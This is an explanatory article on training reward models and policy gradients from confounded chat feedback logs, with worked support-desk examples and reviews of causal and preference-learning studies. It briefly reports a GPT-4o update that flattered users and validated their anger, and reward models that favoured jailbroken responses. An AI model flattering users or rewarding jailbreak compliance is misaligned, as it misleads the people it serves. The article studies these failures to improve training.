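# Learning rewards and policy gradients from confounded feedback logs: when instrumental-variable and proximal methods apply to AI training data

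## What is a confounded feedback log, and how does it mislead training?

A feedback log records what users asked an AI system, what the system answered and how the users rated the answers. Companies that run chat assistants, coding tools and support desks collect these logs in the ordinary course of business, and many would like to train on them. A log is confounded when an unrecorded factor, such as what the user really wanted, influenced both the answer and the rating. Answers and ratings are then correlated for reasons unrelated to the quality of the answers, and a system trained on the log can learn to prefer the worse answer. Researchers in medicine and economics faced this problem long before AI researchers did, because they often have to learn from data that did not come from experiments.

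### What the log holds

Some feedback is explicit, such as a thumbs-up, a star rating or a choice between two answers, but much more of it is implicit. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies clicks, copies and skips, which are easy to collect because users need not rate anything, but hard to interpret. A user who copies an answer probably liked it, but a user who copies nothing may have liked the answer just as much. People copy good answers to factual questions and rarely copy anything from an open-ended chat, so missing feedback is not negative feedback. Missing feedback is a separate problem from confounding, which would remain even if every user rated every answer.

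Developers do train on logged user feedback. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update to the GPT-4o model on 25 April 2025 added a reward signal built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company initially judged that several changes had together weakened its main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Nothing in that account points to confounding. It shows only that a large developer put logged ratings into the reward and then believed they had helped to change the model's behaviour.

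### From ratings to a reward model

A reward model is a function that takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r(x, y), meant to measure how good the response is. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs this number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes the standard recipe, which is to fit a reward model to human judgements and then train a language model to produce responses that score well.

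When the judgements are comparisons between two responses to the same prompt, developers mostly use the Bradley-Terry model:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a preference probability of 0.5, and a lead of one point gives about 0.73. Fitting means choosing r to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the recorded pairs. This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a prompt leaves it unchanged, and the data can determine only relative rewards.

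For single ratings, the developer can use plain regression. With a numerical rating R, the developer picks r to minimise the average of (R − r(x, y))². With a yes-or-no rating, the usual choice is the cross-entropy loss, the average of −R log r(x, y) − (1 − R) log(1 − r(x, y)), where r is now a probability. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives a loss of this form for models that learn from answers marked correct or incorrect. If the model is flexible enough, minimising either loss makes r(x, y) the average rating among the logged cases with that prompt and response, which may not be the right target.

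Pairwise comparisons remove some of the confounding that remains in single ratings. If a user in a bad mood marks every response down equally, the mood lowers both scores in a pair and cancels out of the difference between them.

### The policy and its gradient

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible response. We write π_θ(a | x) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ gives response a to prompt x. In a language model, θ stands for the weights. Learning from logged data involves two policies. The behaviour policy is the rule, human or machine, that chose the logged responses. The target policy is the one the developer wants to evaluate or improve.

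Suppose for the moment that there is a single prompt and that response a earns an average reward r(a) when the system gives it. The expected reward of the policy is

J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a).

The policy gradient is the derivative of J with respect to θ. Training repeatedly adds a small multiple of it to θ, which raises expected reward as long as the gradient is right and the steps are small. To estimate it from samples, one uses the identity ∇π_θ(a) = π_θ(a) ∇log π_θ(a), which follows from the chain rule:

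∇J(θ) = Σ_a π_θ(a) r(a) ∇log π_θ(a) = E[R ∇log π_θ(A)].

So a developer can estimate the gradient of expected reward by drawing responses from the policy, multiplying each reward by ∇log π_θ(A), the direction of change in θ that makes that response more likely, and averaging the results. This estimator is called REINFORCE. Subtracting a fixed baseline from every reward can reduce the estimator's variance without changing its expected value, because ∇log π_θ(A) has mean zero under the policy.

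Logged responses came from a different policy than the one being trained, so developers usually correct for this by weighting each record in proportion to π_θ(a | x) divided by the probability that the behaviour policy chose a. The correction is sound if the developer knows everything that probability depended on.

### Seeing an answer and giving an answer

Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, distinguishes the association P(y | a), which is how often y followed in cases where a happened, from the effect of an intervention P(y | do(a)), which is how often y would follow if someone made a happen. A reward model fitted to a log estimates an association. Policy training needs the effect of an intervention, because the new policy will give its answers to everyone who asks, not only to the people who used to receive them.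 Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, define the value of a language model a as an interventional quantity, E[Y(do(A = a))], the average outcome if the whole population used it.

The two differ because of a confounder, a variable that influences both the action and the outcome. Jin and Syrgkanis give the example of a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates that model highly, so the model's average rating partly reflects who chose it. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) describes a router that sends harder queries to the larger model, which makes the larger model look worse than the smaller one.

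Pairwise comparisons can also be confounded, even if they cancel out a rater's mood. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) describes medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers more than lay users would. Expertise does not cancel out because it changes the preference itself. The paper lists the conditions under which an observed association equals a causal effect. The label must correspond to the responses actually shown, every combination of texts must have some chance of appearing, and there must be no unobserved confounder. The last condition is doubtful when the same users write the prompts and rate the responses.

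A confounder that appears in the log does little harm. If u takes a few recorded values, the analyst can compare like with like inside each and then average over the population:

P(y | do(a)) = Σ_u P(y | a, u) P(u).

Pearl calls quantities of this kind estimands, recipes that turn data into an answer. This recipe needs a column for u.

### Two kinds of user

Suppose half the users of a support desk want a quick answer (U = 0) and half want a detailed one (U = 1). A human agent reads each question, senses from experience which kind of user is writing, and sends either a short or a long answer. The log stores the answer and whether the user was satisfied, but not U.

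| User's intent | Share of users | Agent sends a long answer | Satisfied if short | Satisfied if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick answer (U = 0) | 50% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Depth (U = 1) | 50% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The numbers are invented and kept simple. Users who want depth are hard to please whether the answer is long or short. A long answer raises the satisfaction rate by 0.10 both for them and for users who want a quick answer.

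If the desk sent everyone long answers, the satisfaction rate would be 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.65. If it sent everyone short answers, the rate would be 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.55. In the log, however, 80% of the users who received long answers wanted depth, so their average is 0.2 × 0.90 + 0.8 × 0.40 = 0.50. Of those who received short answers, 80% wanted something quick, so their average is 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.70. Long answers therefore appear 0.20 worse in the log, even though sending them to everyone would produce a satisfaction rate 0.10 higher than sending everyone short ones.

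The gap of 0.30 between those two figures arises because the agent sent long answers to people who were going to be less satisfied anyway. If everyone had received a short answer, the users who got long ones would have averaged 0.40 and the others 0.70.

Now train a policy on this. Let it give a long answer with probability p = σ(θ), whoever is asking. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p). The true expected reward is

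J(θ) = 0.65p + 0.55(1 − p) = 0.55 + 0.10p, so dJ/dθ = 0.10 p(1 − p).

At θ = 0 the policy sends long answers half the time, p(1 − p) = 0.25, and the true gradient is +0.025. A developer who fits a reward model to the log gets scores of 0.50 for long and 0.70 for short, and computes

Ĵ(θ) = 0.50p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 − 0.20p, so dĴ/dθ = −0.20 p(1 − p).

At θ = 0, the estimated gradient is −0.05, twice the size of the true gradient and opposite in sign. The sign stays wrong at every value of θ, so training continues until nearly every answer is short. The developer then expects satisfaction of 0.70, but actual satisfaction has fallen from 0.60 to 0.55, although 0.65 was achievable.

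The standard corrections do not remove the error. The gradient estimate is still −0.05 if we subtract a baseline of 0.60 from the rewards, or if we skip the reward model and apply REINFORCE directly to the log. Weighting by the behaviour policy does not help either, because half the logged answers are long and the target policy at θ = 0 also sends half long, so every weight equals one. The agent's real probabilities were 0.2 and 0.8, depending on U. Weights built from those would recover the true gradient of +0.025, but assigning them to records requires knowing U. The log contains many long and short answers to both kinds of user, so the error does not come from a lack of variety.

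### When the conversation continues

A support exchange may run for many turns, and what the user wants can change between them. The usual model for this is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *A Policy Gradient Method for Confounded POMDPs* (Hong, Qi and Xu, 2023) defines, for each step t, a state S_t that the analyst never sees, an observation O_t that depends on the state, an action A_t, and a reward R_t that depends on the state and the action. The next state S_{t+1} depends on the current state and action. The history H_t is the list of observations and actions so far, (O₁, A₁, …, O_t, A_t). In a conversation, O_t would be the user's message, A_t the reply, R_t a rating, and S_t whatever the user wants or feels. The support desk above is the case with one step, where S₁ is U and the observation carries no information.

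The value of a policy is the expected sum of rewards over T steps when that policy chooses the actions, and its policy gradient is the derivative of that value. The target policy can use only information available to a deployed system, so it takes the form π_θ(A_t | O_t, H_{t−1}). In the confounded problem, the behaviour policy had more information and chose A_t based on S_t itself.

A log is confounded when the behaviour policy chose actions using information that the log omits. A hidden state alone is not enough, because if the policy acted only on the recorded messages, the analyst could account for its choices without knowing the user's mind. In a confounded log, the hidden state S_t influences the action, the reward and the next state together. Hong and colleagues point out that the average reward given S_t, O_t and A_t then generally differs from the average given only the message O_t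 and the action A_t. Treating the message as the whole state therefore biases the gradient.

Tennenholtz, Mannor and Shalit (2019), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observable Environments*, give an example with higher stakes. Suppose a developer teaches a car to drive from traffic-camera footage. Tired drivers have more accidents and, in this example, drive more slowly. The camera does not record tiredness, so a naive learner would conclude that driving fast is safe.

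### Why a bigger log does not help

In the support-desk example, a larger log reduces sampling error but not bias. The naive gradient averages −0.05, with a standard error of about 0.24/√n for n records, which is 0.024 for 100 records and 0.00024 for a million. By chance, it has the correct sign about one time in seven with 25 records and about one time in fifty with 100. With larger logs, it almost always has the wrong sign.

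Hong and colleagues ran the comparison in a simulation with two hidden states, two actions and an observation that matched the state 80% of the time. They measured the error of each estimated gradient as a fraction of the true gradient's length, averaged over 20 runs. The naive estimate barely changed between 500 and 8,000 records, with its error going from 0.115 to 0.110 for one decision and from 0.345 to 0.352 for two. Over the same range, the error of their estimator, which accounts for the hidden state, fell from 0.124 to 0.031 for one decision and from 0.192 to 0.066 for two. The naive method was slightly more accurate at 500 records and one decision. Its errors of 11% and 35% are also too small to reverse a gradient's direction, while the error in the support desk example is three times the size of the gradient. Confounding guarantees a bias that more records don't remove, but the damage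 it does depends on the case.

The deeper reason is that different causal processes can produce the same log. At a hypothetical second support desk, intent plays no role. The agent tosses a coin to decide the length, and 50% of users like a long answer while 70% like a short one. Its log would match the first desk's: half the answers are long, and satisfaction is 0.50 for long answers and 0.70 for short ones. The correct gradient is +0.025 at the first desk and −0.05 at the second. No calculation from the log alone can give the correct gradient for both desks, because their logs are the same.

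Statisticians call a quantity identified if the distribution of the observed data, together with stated assumptions, allows only one value for it. Here the gradient is not identified. Pearl says that passive observation alone cannot give interventional quantities, "regardless of how big the data". His claim is about data without assumptions. If we assumed that the agent chose by tossing a coin, the log would identify the gradient.

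Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about users with a cognitive bias. Their user tries several options, learns from the results, and misperceives some of them at a fixed rate. If the user notices 90% of successes and mistakes 20% of failures for successes, an option that works half the time seems to work 55% of the time. An unbiased user in a world where the option did work 55% of the time would make the same choices with the same probabilities, over any length of observation, so someone who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user made them. The theorem does not directly apply to feedback logs, because its observer sees no ratings, but the method of matching one world to another is the same.

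Training therefore needs information beyond the recorded contexts, responses and ratings. A randomised experiment would provide it, since choosing responses at random breaks the link between intent and response, but Jin and Syrgkanis observe that such experiments disrupt users and stay small. Another option, from econometrics, is an instrument, which shifts the response for reasons unconnected with the user. A newer line of work uses proxies, which are noisy signs of the hidden intent. For the support desk's log, the extra information would have to rule out every gradient except +0.025.

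## When does hidden intent confound the response and the rating?

Some developers already have that extra information, because they know exactly what determined each logged response. The support desk's log was misleading because a human agent sensed what each user wanted and acted on it. If a language model had written the answers from the text of the question alone, the user's intent could have affected them only through that text, and developers could have learned safely from a log that kept it.

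A causal graph makes it easier to check whether a log is safe in this way. It has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences. Confounding arises through back-door paths, which are paths between the response and the rating that begin with an arrow into the response. An analyst can block such a path by comparing only cases with the same value of some variable on it.

### When the log holds everything the model received

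Let X be the context (everything the model received before it answered), A the response, R the rating and U the hidden intent. Intent affects what the user types (U → X) and how they rate the response (U → R). The context sets the model's response probabilities (X → A), and the response affects the rating (A → R). Intent creates one back-door path, A ← X ← U → R, which runs through X.

A language model turns X into a probability for each response and then draws one using random numbers unconnected with the user. Among users who send the same X, the response therefore carries no information about intent, so P(a | x, u) = P(a | x). It follows that

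E[R | a, x] = Σ_u E[R | a, x, u] P(u | a, x)
= Σ_u E[R | a, x, u] P(u | x)
= E[R | do(a), x].

The first line averages over intents. The second replaces P(u | a, x) with P(u | x) because response and intent are independent given x. The third holds because nothing else influences both the response and the rating among users with the same x and u. The analyst doesn't need to know U or what kinds of intent exist.

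Suppose the support desk replaces its agent with such a model. People who want depth write long messages 80% of the time, and people who want a quick answer write them 20% of the time. Satisfaction depends on intent and answer length as before.

| Message | Share of users | Want depth | Model sends a long answer | Satisfied if short | Satisfied if long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 50% | 20% | 20% | 0.70 | 0.80 |
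| Long | 50% | 80% | 80% | 0.40 | 0.50 |

Across all the messages, long answers satisfy 56% of the people who get them and short answers 64%, because long answers go mostly to people who are hard to please. Within each kind of message, long answers do better by 10 percentage points, which is the true effect. Averaging over the two kinds of message gives 65% for long answers and 55% for short ones, the correct figures from the original example.

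*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) describes an early test of this reasoning on the advertising system of Microsoft's search engine, Bing. In its model, a user's intent influences both the query and the clicks, but the system that places the ads receives only the query. The unknown terms for intent therefore cancel when the analyst reweights the log, so the analyst doesn't need to measure intent. The team randomised the threshold an ad must pass to appear in a prominent position, recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks, and predicted what other thresholds would have done. On a separate set of pages with thresholds about 18% lower, the measured results closely matched the predictions.

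The argument requires randomness in the model's responses. If the model always returns its single most probable response, there are no different responses to compare within a context. Real prompts also seldom repeat word for word, so a reward model has to learn from similar contexts, and its accuracy depends on how well it generalises. Finally, the average covers only people who would write x. Other people may rate the response differently, which becomes important below.

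### Over several turns

In a conversation, a bad first answer can annoy the user, which can affect both the next message and the final rating. The annoyance is part of the hidden state, but the model sees it only through the words in the transcript. The log is unconfounded if, at every turn, the response A_t is independent of the hidden states and of how the user would react to each possible response, given the latest message O_t and the history H_{t−1}. Statisticians call this condition sequential ignorability. According to *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020), researchers studying how to learn from logged sequences almost always assume it.

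Under this condition the effect of a sequence of responses can still be computed from the log. For two turns,

E[R | do(a₁, a₂)] = Σ P(o₁) P(o₂ | o₁, a₁) E[R | o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂],

where the sum runs over both messages. The middle factor lets the second message vary as it naturally would after the first response. A tempting shortcut is to compare first responses only among conversations with the same second message, and it goes wrong. Someone who writes "thanks" after a poor first answer is probably easy to please, so a comparison restricted to users who wrote "thanks" makes the poor answer look better than it was.

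Hu and Wager (2021), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes under Sequential Ignorability*, study a related problem. In their example, a health app's users respond differently depending on their mood, which the app does not measure. Mood causes no confounding because the app picks its prompts at random, with known probabilities that depend only on recorded data. But with mood unmeasured, the latest observation does not summarise everything relevant about the past, and they prove that this makes a policy's long-run value harder to estimate than it would be if the state were visible.

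A chat model responds to the whole transcript, so the analyst has to condition on the whole transcript too. This is hard in practice because long transcripts almost never repeat.

### How intent gets back in

The clean case depends on the log containing everything that linked the user to the response. Many real logs fall short of this.

| What produced the logged response | How intent can bypass the logged context | What the log would need |
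|---|---|---|
| A model with a memory, profile or custom instructions missing from the log | Through the missing text | The model's exact input |
| A model or tool that the user selected | Through the user's choice | A record of the choice |
| A router using signals about the user | Through those signals | The signals, or the routing probabilities |
| A human agent | Through anything else the agent saw or heard | Everything the agent had to go on |
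| A user picking among several drafts | Directly | Ratings of drafts the user did not pick |
| Any system, after the analyst reduces the text to a few features | Through the discarded wording | The original text |

Suppose an assistant stores a note that a user likes detailed explanations and adds it to the model's input, but the log keeps only the visible messages. The user's tastes (U) led to the note, which makes answers (A) longer, and they also affect the ratings (R). The path A ← note ← U → R is therefore open, as it was for the agent who guessed at intent. A system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) that is the same for everyone doesn't cause confounding, even if the log omits it. If the developer changed the prompt halfway through, it can cause confounding when the mix of users changed over the same period. A company may also introduce confounding by stripping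 profiles from stored conversations to protect privacy.

The same log can also be confounded for one comparison but not for another. In Jin and Syrgkanis's example, a reader picks a model known for concise prose, which confounds comparisons between models. If the log records which model each reader chose, an analyst can still compare two responses that one model gave to the same prompt, because each reader saw one of them at random.

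Routers raise a similar issue. Frauen and colleagues consider it an open question whether the prompt and logged context are enough to correct for a router's choices. They are enough if the router uses only the logged prompt. If it also uses the customer's subscription or past complaints, the log must include those too, and the answer depends more on engineering records than on statistics.

Human agents confound less often than one might expect. An agent who sees only the stored ticket may draw subtle conclusions about the customer, but the analyst has the same words to work from. The original support desk's log left out the customers' questions, so whatever the agent inferred from them was lost. The problem is harder if the agent also phones the customer, because the ticket doesn't record what the agent learns on the call. Suppose that, for the messages in the earlier table, an agent sends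 long answers to 80% of the people who want depth and 20% of the rest, regardless of what they wrote. Among people with long messages, 43% of those who got long answers are satisfied, compared with 55% of those who got short ones. Long answers therefore look 12 percentage points worse, and the gap is the same among people with brief messages.

The same problem arises when readers choose what they read. Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024) point out in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* that people who use hate speech are more likely both to engage with hateful texts and to rate them well. A developer who wanted a model to unlearn hate speech would then find some of it marked as good. Assigning texts to readers at random, as crowdsourcing platforms do, removes this confounding. A chat user who regenerates an answer until a good one appears and then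 rates it is more like a reader who chooses what to read.

Analysts can also reintroduce confounding into a complete log by discarding text. Bottou and colleagues found an example in Bing's records. Users clicked the second ad on 7.5% of pages where the system expected the top ad to attract many clicks, and on 6.2% of the others. A shopper's query raises the expected clicks on both ads, so this difference doesn't show that a popular top ad helps the ad below it. When the team split the pages by the expected clicks on the second ad, which also depend on the query, the difference reversed: 4.8% against 5.1% in one group and 15.6% against 18.1% in the other. They warned that unknown confounders might reverse it again. A reward model given only a prompt's topic and length faces the same risk.

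### Users who do not rate

The analysis so far assumed that every user leaves a rating. In practice few do, and this can bias even a randomised experiment. Let D = 1 when the user rates. If intent and response both affect whether the user rates, the graph has arrows U → D and A → D. Keeping only the conversations with D = 1 then creates a new association between A and U.

Suppose the support desk tosses a coin to choose the length of each answer. People rate 10% of the answers that have the length they wanted and 5% of the others. Two-thirds of the rated long answers then come from people who wanted depth. Among rated answers, 57% of the long ones and 63% of the short ones are satisfactory. Long answers are really better by 10 points, but in the ratings they appear worse by about 7 (before rounding), even though their length was chosen at random.

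This bias requires both intent and answer length to affect whether a user rates. If people who want depth rate twice as often as others, whatever answer they receive, the rated answers score 57% when long and 47% when short. The 10-point difference is correct, though it describes raters rather than all users. If only length affects the rating rate, the mix of intents among raters is the same for both lengths, so the comparison is also sound.

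Satisfaction can also influence whether users leave a rating. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes users who give feedback when something delights them or, far more often, when something breaks. It cites a deployment where raw feedback implied 34% quality and the corrected estimate was 83%. This selection distorts satisfaction levels more than rankings. Suppose true satisfaction is 65% for one answer length and 55% for the other. If dissatisfied users rate three times as often as satisfied ones, the ratings show 38% and 29%. The odds of a good rating fall by a factor of three for both lengths, so their ranking stays the same. The ranking may change if a long answer also affects how readily an unhappy user complains.

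*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that in LMSYS, a public collection of chatbot conversations, prompts that drew positive or negative feedback in the user's next message were less specific than randomly sampled prompts. This difference alone would not bias a comparison between responses to the same prompt, because the log contains the prompt. But it means that a reward model trained on this feedback learns more from vague requests than their share of the traffic would justify.

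Wang and colleagues try to correct for selection in implicit feedback. They treat copying an answer as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user liked the answer and whether the user would act on liking it. If nobody copied the answer, three of the four combinations are possible. Their method, ImplicitRM, estimates the probability of each one and uses these estimates to train the reward model. They prove that the training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are correct.

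That condition is hard to meet, because a copying rate of 20% fits a 40% chance of liking and a 50% chance of acting as well as it fits the reverse. Only assumptions about how the two chances vary with the text can separate them. The method also assumes that liking and acting are independent given the prompt and response, which is false when a hidden intent drives both. ImplicitRM recovered preferences accurately on three public datasets with simulated decisions to act, but the simulations don't show how real users decide.

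### Users who write their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar hold that users who write their own prompts can confound the data, even if a model generated every response. This seems to contradict the clean case because the two positions define the treatment differently.

For Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, the treatment is the prompt together with the two responses on offer, and the outcome is the user's preference between them. They ask what people in general would prefer if all of them faced that prompt and those responses. A user who writes the prompt has chosen part of the treatment, and the reasons for writing it may also affect the preference. Frauen and colleagues instead count the prompt as context and only the pair of responses as the treatment. For a single response, the two questions are

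E[R | do(x, a)] and E[R | do(a), x].

The first concerns everyone, and the second only the people who would write x.

Suppose 90% of the people who ask a certain question about drug interactions are doctors, and that 80% of doctors and 20% of other people prefer an answer full of technical terms. Then 74% of those who ask the question prefer the technical answer. If doctors are 5% of all users, only 23% of all users would prefer it. A log of model-generated responses identifies the 74%, but identifying the 23% also requires some record of who is a doctor.

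A developer who wants to serve the same population in future needs the 74%. The value of a policy is

J(θ) = Σ_x P(x) Σ_a π_θ(a | x) E[R | do(a), x],

because the policy will meet each prompt from the people who write it. The other quantity matters when those people change. If the product opens to patients and they come to ask half of these questions, the share who prefer the technical answer falls to 50%. It also matters when a reward model carries a lesson from one group's prompts to another's, for example by learning from doctors that technical language is good and then rewarding it in answers to patients. And sometimes the developer does not want to please the people who write a prompt. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* reproduces a conversation in which a user praised the model for complying with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. The praise may be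 an accurate record of what such users like.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the problem on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the more harmless one. They varied a consistency rate ρ, the share of training examples in which the rater's objective matched the kind of prompt. At ρ = 1, raters always judged harmlessness on prompts that invite harm and helpfulness on ordinary requests. Every model trained on this data scored below 55% on test examples that broke the pattern, compared with 50% for guessing. Causally motivated training methods made reward models more robust, but none could recover combinations of objective and prompt type that were missing from the training data, and collecting more data at ρ = 1 would not help.

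A second experiment used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores responses separately on qualities such as truthfulness and following instructions. These qualities were correlated in training, so a reward model could learn to reward the wrong one and fail on responses that had one quality but not the other. This failure can occur without hidden intent. Random sampling from a model does not prevent it if the model's truthful answers are nearly always the ones that follow instructions.

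### Preferences that differ without confounding

People can also disagree about responses without confounding. If a developer shows every user two randomly chosen responses and collects every preference, no unrecorded factor can link the responses to the users. The reward model may still not turn out as the developer intended.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects feedback but is not an input to the reward model. A rater's identity, mood or instructions can be hidden context. The term covers every confounder missing from the reward model's inputs, but hidden context is a confounder only if it also influences the responses.

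They prove that a Bradley-Terry model ranks responses by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. With N possible responses, and p(a, b) the probability that a randomly drawn user prefers a to b, the Borda count is

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_b p(a, b).

It is the average chance that a beats another response. The reason is visible in the fitting procedure. If every pair appears equally often, setting the derivative of the loss with respect to the score r(a) to zero gives

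Σ_b σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ_b p(a, b) = N · BC(a).

The left side rises with r(a), so a higher Borda count always means a higher score.

Borda counts reflect how many people prefer a response but largely miss how strongly they prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-admissions assistant that can mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose this information has a utility of 10 for the 20% of users with low incomes and −1 for everyone else, who find it annoying. Including it has an average utility of +1.2, but 80% of users prefer an answer without it, so a reward model fitted to comparisons will score the answer that includes it lower. Numerical ratings would avoid this problem because least-squares regression converges to the average utility. Comparisons cancel the effect of a rater's mood, as the previous section showed, but they also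 lose the strength of the preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that even unlimited anonymous comparisons cannot in general identify the response with the highest average utility.

The effect is easy to mistake for confounding, because the policy that generated the responses changes the result. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, extend the Borda result to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user assign three responses these rewards:

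| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| Average | 4.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 |

DPO ranks response 2 above response 1 when response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled alternatives. At 4%, it ranks response 1 above response 2, even with unlimited data. The users' preferences are the same in both cases, and the sampling doesn't depend on who the users are.

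Randomising the responses would remove confounding but would not solve this problem. An instrument would not solve it either, because it can at best recover what a randomised experiment would have shown. Information about the raters is more useful. Shirali and colleagues derive a partial correction to DPO that needs only pairs of comparisons from the same user. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, argue for asking people about three responses at a time instead of two.

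A developer can test whether hidden context is present. Siththaranjan and colleagues fit a range of possible scores to each response instead of a single number, and compute r², the share of variation that the visible text explains. On HH-RLHF, one version of their method gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness comparisons alone, 0.77 for the harmlessness comparisons alone and 0.53 for the two combined, where the rater's objective was hidden context. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the jailbroken response to the safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, against 4% for a model trained on harmlessness alone. A low r² is a reason to check how the responses were chosen, because the same value could arise whether they were chosen at random or by an agent that knew what each user wanted.

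## How large is the bias in real feedback data?

To measure the bias in a feedback log, an analyst needs an experiment on the same responses. Companies rarely publish both the log and the experiment's results, which is why much of the evidence consists of accounts of what went wrong after a developer trained on user feedback.

Besides confounding and selection into rating, such failures can also occur because ratings measure the wrong thing, such as how pleasant an answer was instead of whether it helped. A/B tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to different models, help distinguish these causes. Random assignment removes confounding, so confounding can't explain why a bad model wins an A/B test on user ratings. The other two causes remain possible because users still choose whether to rate and still reward what they like.

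### Headlines with and without an experiment

The closest thing to a direct measurement comes from news headlines. The website Upworthy showed randomly chosen readers different headlines and recorded how often they clicked on each. In *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, Loghmani (2025) turned these experiments into a simulated feedback log by keeping only one random headline from each test. Loghmani then trained one language model on the log to predict click rates, and another on the full experiments to predict which of two headlines won. When ranking pairs of headlines from unseen tests, the model trained on the experiments had an AUC of 0.82 and the model trained on the log had an AUC of 0.74, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking.

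Confounding could explain part of this gap. Click rates varied from month to month as the readers and the news changed, and the topics of the headlines changed too. But the log also had only about 26% as many headlines as the experiments, and no pairs to compare. If those two differences didn't improve the model's score, confounding lowered it by at most 0.08. Confounding could be worse in a company's own log, because Upworthy's readers had no influence over which headline they saw.

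Larger models ranked headlines better, but the gap between the two kinds of training stayed about the same. Loghmani also found that the log was of little use for judging its own bias. Developers often penalise large weights to keep a model from fitting every pattern in its data, and they choose the strength of the penalty by testing on records held back from training. The model did best on held-back records from the log at a strength of 18,000, but it ranked headlines from real experiments best at 50,000. The held-back records had the same monthly swings as the training records, so a model that had learned those swings looked better than it was.

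In another experiment, Loghmani planted a marker in the data to see whether training would pick it up. On Academia Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, answers posted on Mondays score higher than those posted on Fridays. Questions and page views follow the same weekly pattern, which suggests that more people visit the site early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every answer posted on a Monday and trained models on the result. The word "Happy" appeared in 1.1% of the original model's answers. It appeared in 13.7% after supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate the answers, and in 21.2% after DPO, which teaches it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

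A model that only imitated the data should produce the greeting about one time in seven, since Monday is one day in seven. The other 7.5 percentage points come from confounding, because the weekday determined both the greeting and the size of the audience. This figure doesn't estimate the bias in an ordinary log, which has no inserted greeting. The weekday would also be easy to adjust for, because the site records the date. DeconfoundLM, the correction Loghmani proposes, subtracts the estimated effect of recorded confounders from the reward.

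### Predicting Love reactions

Meta has compared a reward model's predictions with the results of A/B tests. Users of its Meta AI chatbot can press on a response to add a heart, which the company calls a Love reaction. About 0.1% of responses get one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model on a million logged responses to predict which would receive a heart, oversampling responses with hearts until they made up a tenth of the data. The model reached an AUC of 0.85 on later conversations.

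The team then scored answers to the same 10,000 prompts from ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already A/B tested. The versions with higher average scores had also received more hearts from users, with a correlation of 0.95.

This is good evidence that a log can be useful, because a reward model trained on ordinary traffic put new systems in nearly the right order. The result also fits the previous section's argument about clean logs. Meta's chatbot wrote its answers from the conversation, and the reward model received up to ten turns of it, so users' hidden intent had few ways to affect the answers except through the recorded conversation.

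The correlation is uncertain because it is based on only ten systems. If they are treated as a random sample, the 95% interval is roughly 0.80 to 0.99. The correlation also can't reveal a constant error, since it would be the same if confounding had inflated every system's score by the same amount.

Averaging over 10,000 prompts also hides mistakes about individual answers. Suppose the ten versions differed mainly in how cheerful they were. A reward model that detected only cheerfulness would rank them correctly, but it could not distinguish between two equally cheerful answers to a medical question. Policy training depends on such comparisons between answers to the same prompt. The correlation also concerns hearts, which are not the same as helpfulness.

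Han and colleagues chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. An increase of ten percentage points in the rate at which a user gave hearts was associated with 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. That association may itself be confounded. Someone who enjoys talking to chatbots will probably give more hearts and also come back, even if the answers they get are no better than those other users get. The analysis controlled for the number of prompts on the first day, which captures only part of that enthusiasm.

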